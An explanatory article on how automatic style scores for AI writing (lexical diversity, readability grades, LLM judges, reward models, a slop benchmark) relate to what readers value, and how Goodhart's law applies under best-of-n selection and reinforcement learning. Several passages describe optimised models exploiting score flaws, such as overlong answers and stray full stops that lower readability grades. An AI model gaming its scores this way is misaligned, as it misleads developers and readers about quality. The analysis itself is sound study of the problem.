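# When Automatic Style Scores for AI Writing Stop Tracking What Readers Value

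## How a text is turned into a style score

A style score is a number that software computes from a text's wording or form and that people read as a measure of how good the writing is. Some programs just count words or repeated phrases. Others use a statistical model trained on examples, or a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind today's chatbots, which can rate text as well as write it. According to *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025), people widely regard human evaluation as more convincing, but it is expensive, so developers often use software instead.

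A style score should represent how valuable a text is to its readers. Because this target is hard to measure, the score serves as a proxy, a measurable quantity used in its place. Even a good proxy can stop tracking the target once people select texts or train models to raise the score.

### From the text to a decision

Take a notice that a landlord sends to a tenant:

> The lease ends on 31 May. To renew the lease, sign the renewal form and return the form by 1 May. If the form arrives after 1 May, the lease will not renew.

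The tenant needs to learn that the lease will not renew and will end on 31 May unless they sign the form and send it back by 1 May.

To score the notice, someone first picks a style feature, a property of wording or form that software can detect. One example is lexical diversity, which is how varied the vocabulary is. A program then gives the text a value for that feature, called its automatic label. A common label for lexical diversity is the type–token ratio, the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words. The notice has 33 words, but only 20 are distinct because it repeats words such as "the" (six times), "lease" and "form" (three times each). Its ratio is therefore 20/33, or about 0.61.

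The ratio depends on how a program handles capital letters. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), which defines 14 countable features, converts every word to lower case before computing the ratio. A program that skips this step counts "The" and "the" as different words, which raises the ratio for the same notice to 0.64.

The label becomes a style score when somebody treats it as a measure of quality, and this is the step to be suspicious of. The ratio of 0.61 is correct, but it is a separate claim that a notice with a ratio of 0.75 would be better, and more careful counting does not support that claim. If a developer combines several labels into one score, such as the ratio minus a small amount per word, the weights are also claims about quality. People then use the score to decide whether to send the notice or redraft it, which draft to keep,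 or how to adjust the model that wrote it.

The type–token ratio can stay the same even when a change makes the text wrong. If the "31" in the first sentence is swapped with the "1" in the second, the notice gives the tenant a deadline of 31 May to return the form, which is a month too late, but the ratio is still 0.61.

### Ways of labelling

Counting is the method that needs the fewest resources. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examines which features automatic judges of text overvalue, and it measures length by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in each answer. Anyone who runs the same program on the same text gets the same number. Counts typically err by missing what does not show on the surface. Programs that look for redundancy, for instance, usually count repeated n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. In the notice, "the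 lease" occurs three times, and "the form" and "1 May" twice each. If a fourth sentence said "A late return means the tenancy expires," the tenant would learn nothing new, but the count would not change because the sentence repeats no two-word phrase. Ito and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of such counts. They also warn that readability formulas such as Flesch–Kincaid, which combine words per sentence and syllables per word with fixed weights, can mislead.

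Coherence is harder to count, so researchers often use a trained classifier, a model that learns to assign labels from examples that already have them. They create these examples with little effort by taking ordinary texts and shuffling the sentences or inserting stray ones, then train the classifier to tell the damaged versions from the originals. But the classifier learns whatever separates the two groups, and real incoherent writing seldom looks like a shuffled text. Ito and colleagues cite work in which classifiers that did well on the artificial test could still do poorly on the output of real systems. Sometimes the classifier relies on a difference unrelated to style. *StylOch at PAN* (2025), which describes a classifier built on the frequencies of thousands of linguistic items, notes that features for punctuation and spaces can pick up a redundant space at the start of a paragraph,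 left there by whoever processed the file.

The remaining option is to ask a language model. Bharadwaj and colleagues labelled jargon and vagueness this way. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, a question with two answers and had it reply yes or no on whether each answer contained vagueness. Their prompt doesn't define vagueness, so the label depends on what GPT-4o has learned about how people use the word. This is convenient when nobody can write down a definition, but it also leads to the typical errors, in which the reply shifts with the wording of the request or describes things that are not in the text. *Attribute-Based Activation Steering of LLMs for Group-Specific Explanation Generation* (2026) uses 92 prompts to draw out features of an author's style, and reports adding "If not, keep the answer short" to some of them because the model otherwise made things up. Companies also update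 commercial models often, so a label from last year may be impossible to reproduce.

### Scores learned from human comparisons

None of the labels so far includes a reader's opinion of the whole text. To get that, developers usually collect pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees a request and two answers and picks the better answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues also let participants declare a tie and required them to justify their choice briefly. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

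A reward model is a model trained on many such comparisons to give any single answer a quality score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If two answers have scores s₁ and s₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂)).

When two texts have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen over the other. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring text's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a score of 7 is meaningful only in comparison with another text's score.

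An LLM judge needs no such training. An evaluator prompts an existing language model to grade a text or pick the better of two, then combines the verdicts into a win rate for one system over another. Ito and colleagues list the known problems, including that small changes to the prompt can alter the verdict and that judges tend to rate longer texts higher. Reward models and LLM judges can both come to rely on style features without being given a list of them, perhaps partly because length or list formatting often accompanied the answers that people chose.

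### What people do with a score

How much harm a flawed score can do depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how hard people select texts or train models to raise it.

Using style features only to describe texts puts no pressure on the writing to score well. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compares machine and human writing along the linguist Douglas Biber's dimensions, which are based on features that occur together. For example, few past-tense verbs and few third-person pronouns point to a text with little narrative. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) fed the rates of Biber's features into a simple statistical classifier to tell apart reports by students, experts and LLMs. The classifier named the right source for 99.46% of the test texts. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but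 AI Editors Do Not* reached at least 92% in every domain it tried, using its 14 counted features. These results show that style features carry a lot of information about where a text came from, but not whether it is any good for its reader.

Ranking and filtering put some optimization pressure on the score. A developer scores many texts and keeps the highest-scoring ones, either to show a user or to train another model. The standard procedure is best-of-n, in which a model writes n answers to the same request and the program returns the one with the highest score. Someone could ask for 16 versions of the lease notice and keep the one with the highest type–token ratio, without changing the model that wrote them.

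The usual gauge of pressure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it compares the texts that survive selection with the model's ordinary output. For best-of-n, as *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) recounts, it is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n.

With natural logarithms, the bound is 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 4.55 for n = 256. It grows so slowly that reaching 10 would take about 60,000 drafts per request.

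*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) generates 256 answers per prompt and sorts them by score from lowest to highest. If a program draws n of them at random and keeps the highest-scoring one, it keeps the answer at rank i with probability C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(256, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The other n − 1 answers must all come from the i − 1 ranked below it. The program keeps the top answer with probability n/256, which is half the time at n = 128. The same 256 answers can be used for every n, so researchers do not have to rerun the model. Averaging a second, more trusted score with these probabilities as weights shows how quality changes as n increases and the program selects more strongly for the first score.

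Training on the score goes furthest, since it changes the writer. In reinforcement learning the model writes an answer, the answer's score serves as a reward, and an algorithm shifts the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes one common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, as a long series of small updates of this kind. The score can come from a reward model, or it can be something as crude as a word count. Because the updates can carry a model a long way from where it began, developers usually subtract a penalty for distance:

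reward = score − β × log(p_new / p_start).

Here p_new and p_start are the probabilities that the model in training and the starting model give to the text, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* uses β = 0.005, so a text that the new model is a million times likelier to write than the starting model loses about 0.07 points. Whether a penalty of that size restrains the model depends on the scale of the score. The penalty also does not depend on whether a change helps readers.

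Ranking best-of-n and reinforcement learning on one scale of pressure is a bit imprecise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that, at the same KL divergence, reinforcement learning tends to produce both a smaller early improvement and a smaller later decline than best-of-n. Training still belongs at the top of the scale because further updates can keep moving the model further from its starting point, while best-of-n can only return text that the unchanged model could already write.

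### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people use it as the goal. It comes from British monetary policy. Around 1970 the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, helped to estimate how much money people and firms would hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, which the Bank used as one argument for dropping its direct controls on bank lending in 1971, because a stable relationship would let it rely on interest rates alone.

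Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for broad money, the measure the Bank had chosen to watch. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, attributes much of this to the change of policy itself. Banks were now competing for deposits, and they paid such high interest on large ones that some customers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing it again. This artificially inflated the money figures. Critics blamed lax policy instead. But the relationship held up for narrow money, which leaves out those interest-bearing deposits, and Goodhart noticed that in other countries, too, the indicator a central bank preferred was almost always the one that failed worst.

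Goodhart stated his law in what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference in Sydney. The host, the Reserve Bank of Australia, lists his paper "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" as the first reference to the law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) reproduces the original wording, which is that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Goodhart's later, blunter version refers to governments and leaves out "tend to". Without that hedge, the law is harder to defend.

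The shorter version most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an essay on the auditing of British universities that draws on a chapter by Keith Hoskin from the year before. In the passage as reprinted in Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)*, she next writes that the more people expect exam performance, the worse it distinguishes between individuals. Strathern's "target" is the number people aim at, but with style scores "target" means the thing the number stands for, so her "measure" corresponds to the proxy.

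Machine-learning researchers apply the law to cases where optimising against a reward model makes the output worse by the standard the reward model was supposed to capture. Manheim and Garrabrant also include the milder case where further optimisation is merely ineffective. In the lease notice example, optimisation would be ineffective if it raised the type–token ratio without changing how much the tenant understood, and harmful if it led the tenant to miss the 1 May date.

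## How well automatic style labels agree with readers

When texts are selected, or models trained, to raise a style score, how much its agreement with readers can fall depends partly on how strong that agreement was beforehand. On texts produced without such selection or training, researchers have mostly found little agreement between automatic labels and readers' opinions, and sometimes none.

A mismatch between labels and readers can have several causes. Label error occurs when the program measures a feature incorrectly, such as when a repetition counter misses a paraphrase. A missing dimension is something readers care about that no label covers, such as whether the lease notice gives the correct deadline. Readers may also disagree, as when one tenant wants three lines and another wants to know what happens if the form gets lost in the post. Better counting can fix label error, and an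 extra label can sometimes cover a missing dimension, but neither helps when readers want different things.

### What editors call slop

Readers use "slop" to mean generic, low-value text that seems machine-made, but the term has no agreed definition. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 experts to define it and list its signs. Six worked in natural language processing, five in writing, and the rest in machine learning, engineering, linguistics and philosophy. Only 11 had come across the term applied to generated content before. The researchers sorted the answers into seven kinds of fault, or codes, and looked for software that could measure each one.

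| Theme | Code | What counts as a fault | Automatic measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information utility | Density | Many words, little information | Predictability of the words, ideas per word |
| Information utility | Relevance | Content that does not address the request or topic | None they trust |
| Information quality | Factuality | False or invented claims | None they trust |
| Information quality | Bias | A one-sided view, or no point of view where the text needs one | Share of subjective words |
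| Style quality | Structure | Repeated wording, formulaic patterns | Compressibility, repeated grammatical templates |
| Style quality | Coherence | Poor organisation, hard to follow | None they trust |
| Style quality | Tone | Unnatural, wordy, needlessly complex or ill-fitting language | Word counts and readability formulas, for part of it |

Nine of the 19 experts mentioned poor relevance, more than any other fault. Seven mentioned factual errors and seven mentioned repetition. Of these three faults, a program can count only repetition from the wording, so any style score leaves out a good part of what the experts object to.

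To test whether people could apply the codes, Shaib and colleagues hired professional copy-editors and kept three after a trial round, all with at least 15 years of experience. Each editor read 71 news articles and 41 short answers to search queries. People wrote some of the news articles and AI models wrote the others, in some cases with instructions to avoid the usual signs. The editors first marked each text as slop or not, then highlighted and coded the faulty passages. All three read the same 45 articles and 10 answers so that the researchers could measure agreement.

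For the yes-or-no verdict they used Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of texts on which two people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each labeled texts at random at their usual rate. The editors called 36% of texts slop on average. Two people labeling at random at that rate would still agree on about 54% of texts (0.36² + 0.64²), and their κ would be 0. The three pairs of editors had κ values of −0.12, 0.11 and 0.01.

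Shaib and colleagues caution that κ can look too low when one answer is uncommon. They also report Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, with values of 0.07, 0.21 and 0.16. These values still show little agreement beyond chance, because two people who each called 36% of texts slop at random would get an AC1 of about 0.15. The editors agreed somewhat more on news alone, with κ between −0.15 and 0.29 and AC1 between 0.12 and 0.42.

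The editors agreed much more about where the faults were. Depending on the pair, between 64% and 80% of highlighted passages overlapped with one the other editor had highlighted, regardless of which codes they assigned. Some of this overlap is because one editor highlighted 12.6 passages per news article, compared with 3.7 for the editor who highlighted least, and heavy highlighting makes overlap more likely. Still, the editors seem to have disagreed less about what was wrong with a text than about whether it was bad enough to call slop.

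The editors also weighed the faults differently. One editor's verdicts were associated with low density, irrelevance, factual errors and bias. Only low density predicted another editor's verdicts, and no fault code reliably predicted the verdicts of the editor who highlighted heavily.

When the researchers pooled all three editors, each of the seven codes predicted the verdict, with relevance the strongest, but the predictive codes differed by kind of text. In news, they were coherence, tone, density, relevance and bias. In question answering, where the passages averaged 55 words, they were factuality and structure. Readers of such short answers presumably care more about whether they are true than about their voice. The link between codes and verdicts should not be given too much weight, because the same people supplied both and their guide told them to highlight passages if they had answered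 yes.

### Predicting the verdict by machine

Shaib and colleagues then tried to predict the editors' verdicts from features that software can extract. They fitted two kinds of simple linear model and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen slop text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen text that isn't slop. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The best results were 0.64 (± 0.06) for one kind of model and 0.68 (± 0.09) for the other, both using only syntactic features, such as the depth of the sentence structure and the number of noun phrases. Adding word-based features and the automatic measures for the codes did not help. Five codes significantly predicted slop, but the researchers had no reliable automatic measure for three of them, including relevance and coherence.

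Language models did no better, even with the same guide as the editors. Agreement with the editors was κ = 0.01 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 0.03 for its o3-mini and −0.01 for DeepSeek-V3. The models labeled 3% to 8% of texts as slop, compared with about a third for the editors. Of the texts GPT-5 labeled as slop, 38% had the same human label, hardly more than for texts picked at random.

When Shaib and colleagues asked GPT-5 about one code at a time, it marked at least one fault in 80% of news articles, and the editors did so in 82%. Of the articles GPT-5 marked, 81% also had a human mark. The researchers take this to suggest that the model largely agrees with people about which articles contain slop, but articles chosen at random would match about as often, because editors marked 82% of all articles.

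These models are old by now, and a newer one might be a better judge, but this data could not be used to show it. Suppose each reader's rating is the sum of a part all readers share and a personal part, and any two readers' ratings correlate at r. Even a score that captured the shared part perfectly would correlate with a single reader's ratings at only √r, which is about 0.22 if r is 0.05. The editors' κ with one another was about as close to zero as GPT-5's κ with the editors, so the experiment does not show that GPT-5 is a worse judge of slop than a fourth editor would have been.

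*HoWToBench* (2026), a benchmark that splits writing quality into a tree of smaller traits, reports better agreement than this between human experts, with κ = 0.56 and a correlation of 0.67. That would put the ceiling on correlation with a single expert at about 0.82. The LLM judges GPT-4o and GLM-4 still correlated very poorly with the humans, so disagreement among readers can't fully explain the result. All five judges in the comparison correlated with one another at more than 0.5. They may share the same errors, so checking one LLM judge against another is a poor substitute for asking readers.

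Automatic metrics also agree only weakly with readers about stories. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared seven metrics with people's ratings of 200 short stories, half written by humans and half by language models. People rated the stories on creativity and ten related qualities. Most correlations were between −0.2 and 0.2. The strongest was 0.29, between how repetitive the grammar was and how elaborate readers found the story. A metric called the Creativity Index had a correlation of 0.07 with rated creativity.

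Tutone and colleagues also used an LLM judge, which gave every AI story five out of five for creativity and the human stories an average of 4.90. Readers gave the AI stories 3.27 and the human stories 3.16, a difference small enough to be chance. The judge favoured the AI stories, and it gave nearly everything such high marks that its scores are almost useless for ranking.

A low correlation does not reveal its cause. The clearest sign that the labels miss a dimension would be readers agreeing on a difference that none of the labels show. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) reports a small example, in which 21 people wrote opinion pieces with a chatbot, half of them after being warned that a detector would scan their text. When 251 judges compared the pieces in pairs and chose the one "written by a human", they picked the warned writer's piece 54% of the time. Yet the two groups of texts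 did not differ detectably in lexical diversity, sentence structure or any other feature that Tabach measured. This result is only suggestive because, with so few writers, one or two convincing ones could account for the 54%, and a real difference in some feature could easily have gone undetected.

### A slop score made of counts

Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026), in *SlopBench*, gave up on capturing all of slop and counted a few surface habits instead. All three authors work at Slashy, a company that sells an AI-assisted email client and chooses among outside models for it, so their ranking bears on their employer's purchases. They had 18 models do 112 writing tasks (emails, essays, social posts and workplace chat) up to ten times each, which produced 19,928 outputs. Every model gets four scores from 0 to 100, where higher means more slop:

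- Length (C) is how far the outputs exceed the task's word limit.
- Openers (T) is how often the model's attempts at one task begin with the same five words.
- Rhythm (R) is how much less the paragraphs vary in length than in human writing of the same kind.
- Tells (L) is how much more often stock constructions such as "reach out" occur than in human writing.

The overall score is

0.35C + 0.30T + 0.20R + 0.15L.

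The authors chose these weights by hand and did not fit them to any reader's judgments.

The length score, C, shows how an accurate count can produce a misleading label. For an output of n words on a task with an upper limit of u words, the excess is n/u − 1, or zero if the output is within the limit. C is the average excess times 100, capped at 100. DeepSeek V4 Pro's median output was 28% below the limit. But on a task that asked for 25 to 70 words, three of its replies ran from 2,150 to 2,454 words. The longest has an excess of 34, as much as 34 replies at double the limit combined. Mostly because of those three replies out of 1,120, the model got the worst length score of all 18 models, at 19.2. Capping each reply's excess at 1 before averaging would have lowered its score to 8.3.

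The other scores also have problems. The rhythm score separates the models only in email. In workplace chat every model scores zero on rhythm, which still makes up a fifth of the weight. The human essays and social posts have no usable paragraphs, so for those kinds of writing the formula drops rhythm and scales up the other weights. The tells score is meant to rise gradually with overuse, but it mostly jumps between the fixed values that the rule assigns. Of the 64 median scores, one for each construction in each kind of writing, only one fell strictly between those values. The opener score counts ordinary greetings as repetition. The authors dropped a lexical diversity score because it ran in the opposite direction from what it should have.

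Five of the 18 models are enough to show how much depends on the weights:

| Model | Overall | Length | Openers | Rhythm | Tells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 40.6 | 4.7 | 91.2 | 6.1 | 43.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 35.6 | 17.8 | 65.8 | 6.9 | 35.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 26.8 | 3.6 | 56.3 | 18.3 | 27.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.8 | 19.2 | 24.8 | 1.2 | 43.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 21.1 | 8.0 | 32.2 | 12.6 | 35.5 |

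With the published weights, the four averages combine to about 21 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 26 for GPT-5.4 Mini, so DeepSeek looks cleaner. The overall column differs a little because of the dropped rhythm scores. With weights of 0.40 each for length and tells and 0.10 each for openers and rhythm, DeepSeek gets about 27 and GPT-5.4 Mini about 20, which reverses the ranking. It's hard to say why a reader should prefer one set of weights to the other.

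Roongta and colleagues tried 500 random sets of weights, and none preserved the full order of the 18 models. Mistral Large ranked sloppiest in 97% of them and Kimi K2.6 cleanest in 58%. They also kept the weights fixed and resampled the tasks to see how much the ranking depended on the choice of tasks. Only Mistral Large kept a single rank, while DeepSeek V4 Pro ranged from 8th to 18th. So the benchmark identifies one model that repeats its openings far more than the others, but it can't show that a model ranks exactly fifth.

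To compare slop scores with readers' judgments, the authors ran a website where visitors saw two outputs for the same task, without the models' names, and picked the sloppier one. The site converted these votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess, with higher ratings for models whose writing seemed cleaner. If the slop scores matched visitors' impressions, models with high scores would have low ratings, and the correlation would be strongly negative. The correlation was actually −0.115, with a 95% interval from −0.55 to +0.37.

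The crowd data are too noisy to show that the four counts miss what readers notice. When Roongta and colleagues simulated the votes as if all 18 models were equally sloppy, 90% of a model's simulated ratings fell between 1424 and 1577. Of the 18 real ratings, 15 are also in that range. Ratings that look this much like chance could not correlate well with anything, however good the counts were. The researchers estimate that a usable ranking would need thousands of balanced comparisons.

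They also tried Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, on 18 outputs from six of the models. It correctly labelled all 18 as 100% AI-generated, so its scores did not distinguish better machine writing from worse, at least in this small sample.

The company's public leaderboard uses a different formula, which gives 40% of the weight to the noisy crowd ratings. Its ranking correlates with the paper's at only 0.21. The paper itself reports this, and the outputs and scoring code are public, so anyone can apply other weights.

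### Whether readers want the same thing

Correlating a score with readers' judgments assumes that readers broadly want the same thing. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, suspected that this assumption explains why some studies find that people prefer AI stories and others find the reverse. They combined five datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers and computed 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, lexical diversity and how much the emotional tone varies. They trained a separate model for each reader to predict which of two stories that reader had rated higher. They then sorted the readers into two clusters by how much each reader's model relied on each feature.

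One cluster of surface-focused readers, mostly lay people, made choices that depended more on readability, sentence complexity and varied vocabulary. The other cluster, of holistic readers, was mostly critics and professional writers, and their choices depended more on the range of themes, rhetorical variety, sentence rhythm and shifts in sentiment. Readers preferred the AI story in 57.59% of comparisons in a dataset with lay readers and in 2.16% in one with literary experts.

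The clusters are accurate enough as a description, but the two groups of readers differed in what they read as well as in expertise. The lay readers behind the 57.59% figure compared film synopses by a small language model with ones by average writers, while the experts behind the 2.16% figure compared AI stories with stories from *The New Yorker*. Lay readers might well have preferred the *New Yorker* stories too. Both groups would have to read the same stories to separate differences in taste from differences in material.

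Votes on chatbot answers avoid part of this problem, because all voters judge models from the same pool. Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked up to 20 models separately for each of the 115 voters with at least 25 votes. The average correlation between the personal rankings and the overall ranking was 0.04, or almost none, when they used the Bradley–Terry model, but 0.43 when they used Elo ratings on the same votes.

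Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that overall rankings fail most individuals, but the data are thin for such a strong claim. These voters asked about 59 questions each on average, so with 20 models a typical voter saw each model around six times. A ranking based on so few appearances would be mostly noise even if all 115 people had identical tastes. The average also moves from 0.04 to 0.43 with the choice of formula, which suggests that the votes do not determine the personal rankings very well. Testing the claim would take a simulation like the one for the SlopBench crowd, with voters who all share one taste and cast as few votes as these people did.

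The best evidence so far that readers differ comes from Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, which uses 115,396 votes from the same website. They estimated how widely tastes for particular features vary across the population, rather than ranking models for each person. An LLM judge scored every answer for accuracy, so they could estimate what users prefer when accuracy is equal. In their model, each user has a weight for each feature, and the weights follow a bell curve. For tables, the curve has a mean of 0.16 and a standard deviation of 0.78. The average user slightly prefers an answer with a table, which would win 54% of the time against an otherwise identical answer without one. But the 42% of users whose weights fall below zero would rather not have the table.

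A score that rewards tables would push in the wrong direction for two users in five, even if the program counted every table correctly. Emoji divide users even more evenly, with 46% against them. The great majority agree on length, with only 9% preferring shorter answers. Accuracy had the largest effect on choices overall, though by the model's estimate 16% of users give it no weight.

These percentages depend on the bell-curve assumption. Fradkin and colleagues also treat every vote as independent instead of following individual people, so part of the spread may come from the same person wanting a table for one question and not for the next. Even then, a style score with a fixed reward for tables would be wrong for about half of that person's questions, instead of for about half of the people.

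Some evidence suggests that the setting matters in this way. In *Contextuality and Contradictions*, Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) collected the reasons people give for suspecting that a text is machine-written, using 74 surveys of students in Vermont and notices that Wikipedia editors had placed on articles. Students named neutrality and a lack of emotion, while Wikipedia editors named enthusiasm and a promotional tone. The researchers argue that both groups are reacting more to a poor fit between the text and its setting than to any fixed list of features. The evidence is limited because both groups were trying to spot AI rather than judge quality, and three editors placed about 70% of the notices. Still, even if a program labelled enthusiasm perfectly, a score that penalised it would suit an encyclopedia article but not a personal essay.

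## Why raising a style score can lower quality

Weak agreement with readers limits how much good a style score can do, but it doesn't explain how raising the score could do harm. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimisation breaks the link between a measure and a goal. With style scores, a developer may select texts that rate highly because of errors in the score (regressional), push the score beyond the range where anyone checked it (extremal), or change a symptom of good writing without changing its cause (causal). The fourth occurs when a writer deliberately writes to raise the score (adversarial). Several of these often happen together, but they are worth separating because they call for different remedies and because ordinary noise in the score can't make writing worse on its own.

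### Selecting for noise

Every score is slightly wrong about every text, and the highest-scoring text out of many is usually one that the score overrates. Suppose that score and quality each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that their correlation is 0.4, which is higher than any of the automatic metrics for short stories reached. A text with score s then has an expected quality of 0.4s. If a program scores 100 drafts and keeps the highest, the winner averages about 2.5 on the score but only 1.0 on quality. That is still better than a random draft, which averages 0, but about one winner in seven will be worse than the average draft.

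Manheim and Garrabrant regard this failure as unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, treats it as the easiest to correct, because Bayes' rule gives the right discount. Multiplying the score by 0.4, the discount in this example, corrects the forecast of quality but doesn't change which draft ranks first, unless the score is noisier for some drafts than for others. Suppose quality rises by only 0.2 per point among short drafts, where a few words can change the type–token ratio sharply. A short draft scoring 2.5 then has an expected quality of 0.5, and a long one scoring 2.0 has 0.8, so the long draft is the better choice.

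*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a blog post on the four types, objects that this is just the irreducible error of an imperfect correlation, whereas Goodhart's law is about things going unexpectedly wrong. The objection seems fair when the errors follow a bell curve. Gao, Schulman and Hilton prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that if quality and noise are independent and both follow bell curves, expected quality always rises with the score, though by less than the score does.

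Choosing the highest-scoring draft from a larger set can lower quality when the scoring errors include rare, very large ones. Suppose one draft in 1,000 contains a formatting glitch that makes the program return the maximum score, whatever the draft says. With 100 drafts, the glitch seldom appears, and the winner's quality averages 0.91. With 1,000 drafts, at least one has the glitch 63% of the time, and the average drops to 0.48. With 10,000, a glitched draft nearly always wins, so the developer usually ends up with a draft of average quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses mathematically how score and quality diverge. When errors follow a bell curve, the effect is very weak. When very large errors are common enough compared with very large differences in quality, score and quality correlate negatively among the top scorers.

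### Leaving the tested range

A score can also be accurate for every text anyone has tested and wrong about the texts that optimisation goes on to produce. Let the quality of a text with style score s be

quality = s − 0.25s².

If quality equals s − 0.25s², where s is the style score, then texts with scores spread evenly from −1 to 1 will show a correlation of about 0.99 between score and quality. The best-fitting straight line rises one point in quality per point of score, and the squared term looks minor because it never exceeds 0.25 in this range. But quality peaks at s = 2, returns to its s = 0 level at s = 4, and falls to −3 at s = 6, where the straight line predicts about 5.9.

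Collecting more texts that score between −1 and 1 would only make the researcher more confident. To find the peak, someone has to collect texts that score 2 or higher and ask readers about them, preferably before a model learns to write such texts.

In this example the researcher's formula is too simple, a problem Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency. They distinguish this from a change in regime, where the relationship itself changes beyond some threshold. For example, each line of explanation a landlord adds might improve the lease notice until it runs onto a second page, which some tenants never turn to. A formula fitted to one-page notices could predict their quality exactly and still be wrong about longer ones.

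Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate the problem. If the longer answer is always the better one in a reward model's training comparisons, the model may learn to reward length without limit. They mention that in other experiments, optimised models wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones. Researchers have measured a similar pattern with dense text, where readers' preference rises and then falls as density increases.

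### Changing a symptom but not its cause

Clear writers tend to write short sentences, but it doesn't follow that shortening the sentences makes a text clear. The Flesch–Kincaid grade, a readability formula, estimates the American school grade a reader needs in order to understand a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59.

Take a 17-word version of the landlord's instruction:

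> To renew the lease, sign the renewal form and return the form to us by 1 May.

With 21 syllables, this has a grade of 5.6. Now add two full stops:

> To renew the lease, sign. The renewal form and return the. Form to us by 1 May.

The words and their order are unchanged, but the average sentence length falls from 17 words to 5.67, which lowers the grade by 0.39 × 11.33 = 4.42, to 1.2. According to the formula, a child in the first year of school could now read the instruction, yet the tenant is worse off.

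The formula was reasonable for the setting it came from. Tanprasert and Kauchak recount in *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric* (2021) that Kincaid and colleagues derived it in 1975 by testing 531 US Navy personnel on 18 passages from training manuals. People wrote those passages, presumably without stray full stops. In writing like that, sentence length and difficulty go together because both depend on how complicated the material is and how well the writer has organized it. Only adding full stops shortens the sentences without making the material simpler or better organized. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation.

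They also describe two less obvious causal failures. The first occurs when people act on a common cause of the measure and the goal. If a company trains all its staff in plain writing, everyone's sentences get shorter and everyone may well become clearer. But the remaining differences in grade are then weak evidence of who is clearest, so the company can no longer use the grade to pick the best writer, even though nothing has got worse. The second occurs when people set a step that lies between the goal and the measure. Suppose clear thinking leads a writer to a good outline, and the outline leads to short sentences. If the company gives everyone the same outline, their sentences will be short whether or not they have thought clearly.

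Tanprasert and Kauchak tested ways to manipulate a readability grade, using the output of five programs that simplify news sentences. For one program, Dress-Ls, inserting a full stop at a random place in every sentence cut the grade from 5.02 to 1.42. When they also replaced the longest word in each sentence with "the", the grade fell to 0.16. Inserting an extra "the" had little effect because it lowers the average number of syllables per word but lengthens the sentence.

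Two other common measures, which compare the output with simplifications written by people, did little to reveal the problem. When every sentence got a random full stop, SARI, which checks the words a program adds, keeps and deletes, fell from 0.363 to 0.361, and BLEU, which counts matching runs of words, fell from 0.237 to 0.195. With full stops added to just one sentence in ten, Dress-Ls would have had the best grade of the five programs and still led on SARI and BLEU. Tanprasert and Kauchak did not ask readers to rate the altered sentences, but the random full stops probably didn't help anyone.

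They recommend reporting sentence length and syllables per word separately, because a single grade doesn't show how a program achieved it. Hybrid, another of the five programs, produced the shortest sentences, averaging 12.4 words, without splitting any, so it must have deleted material that a reader might want.

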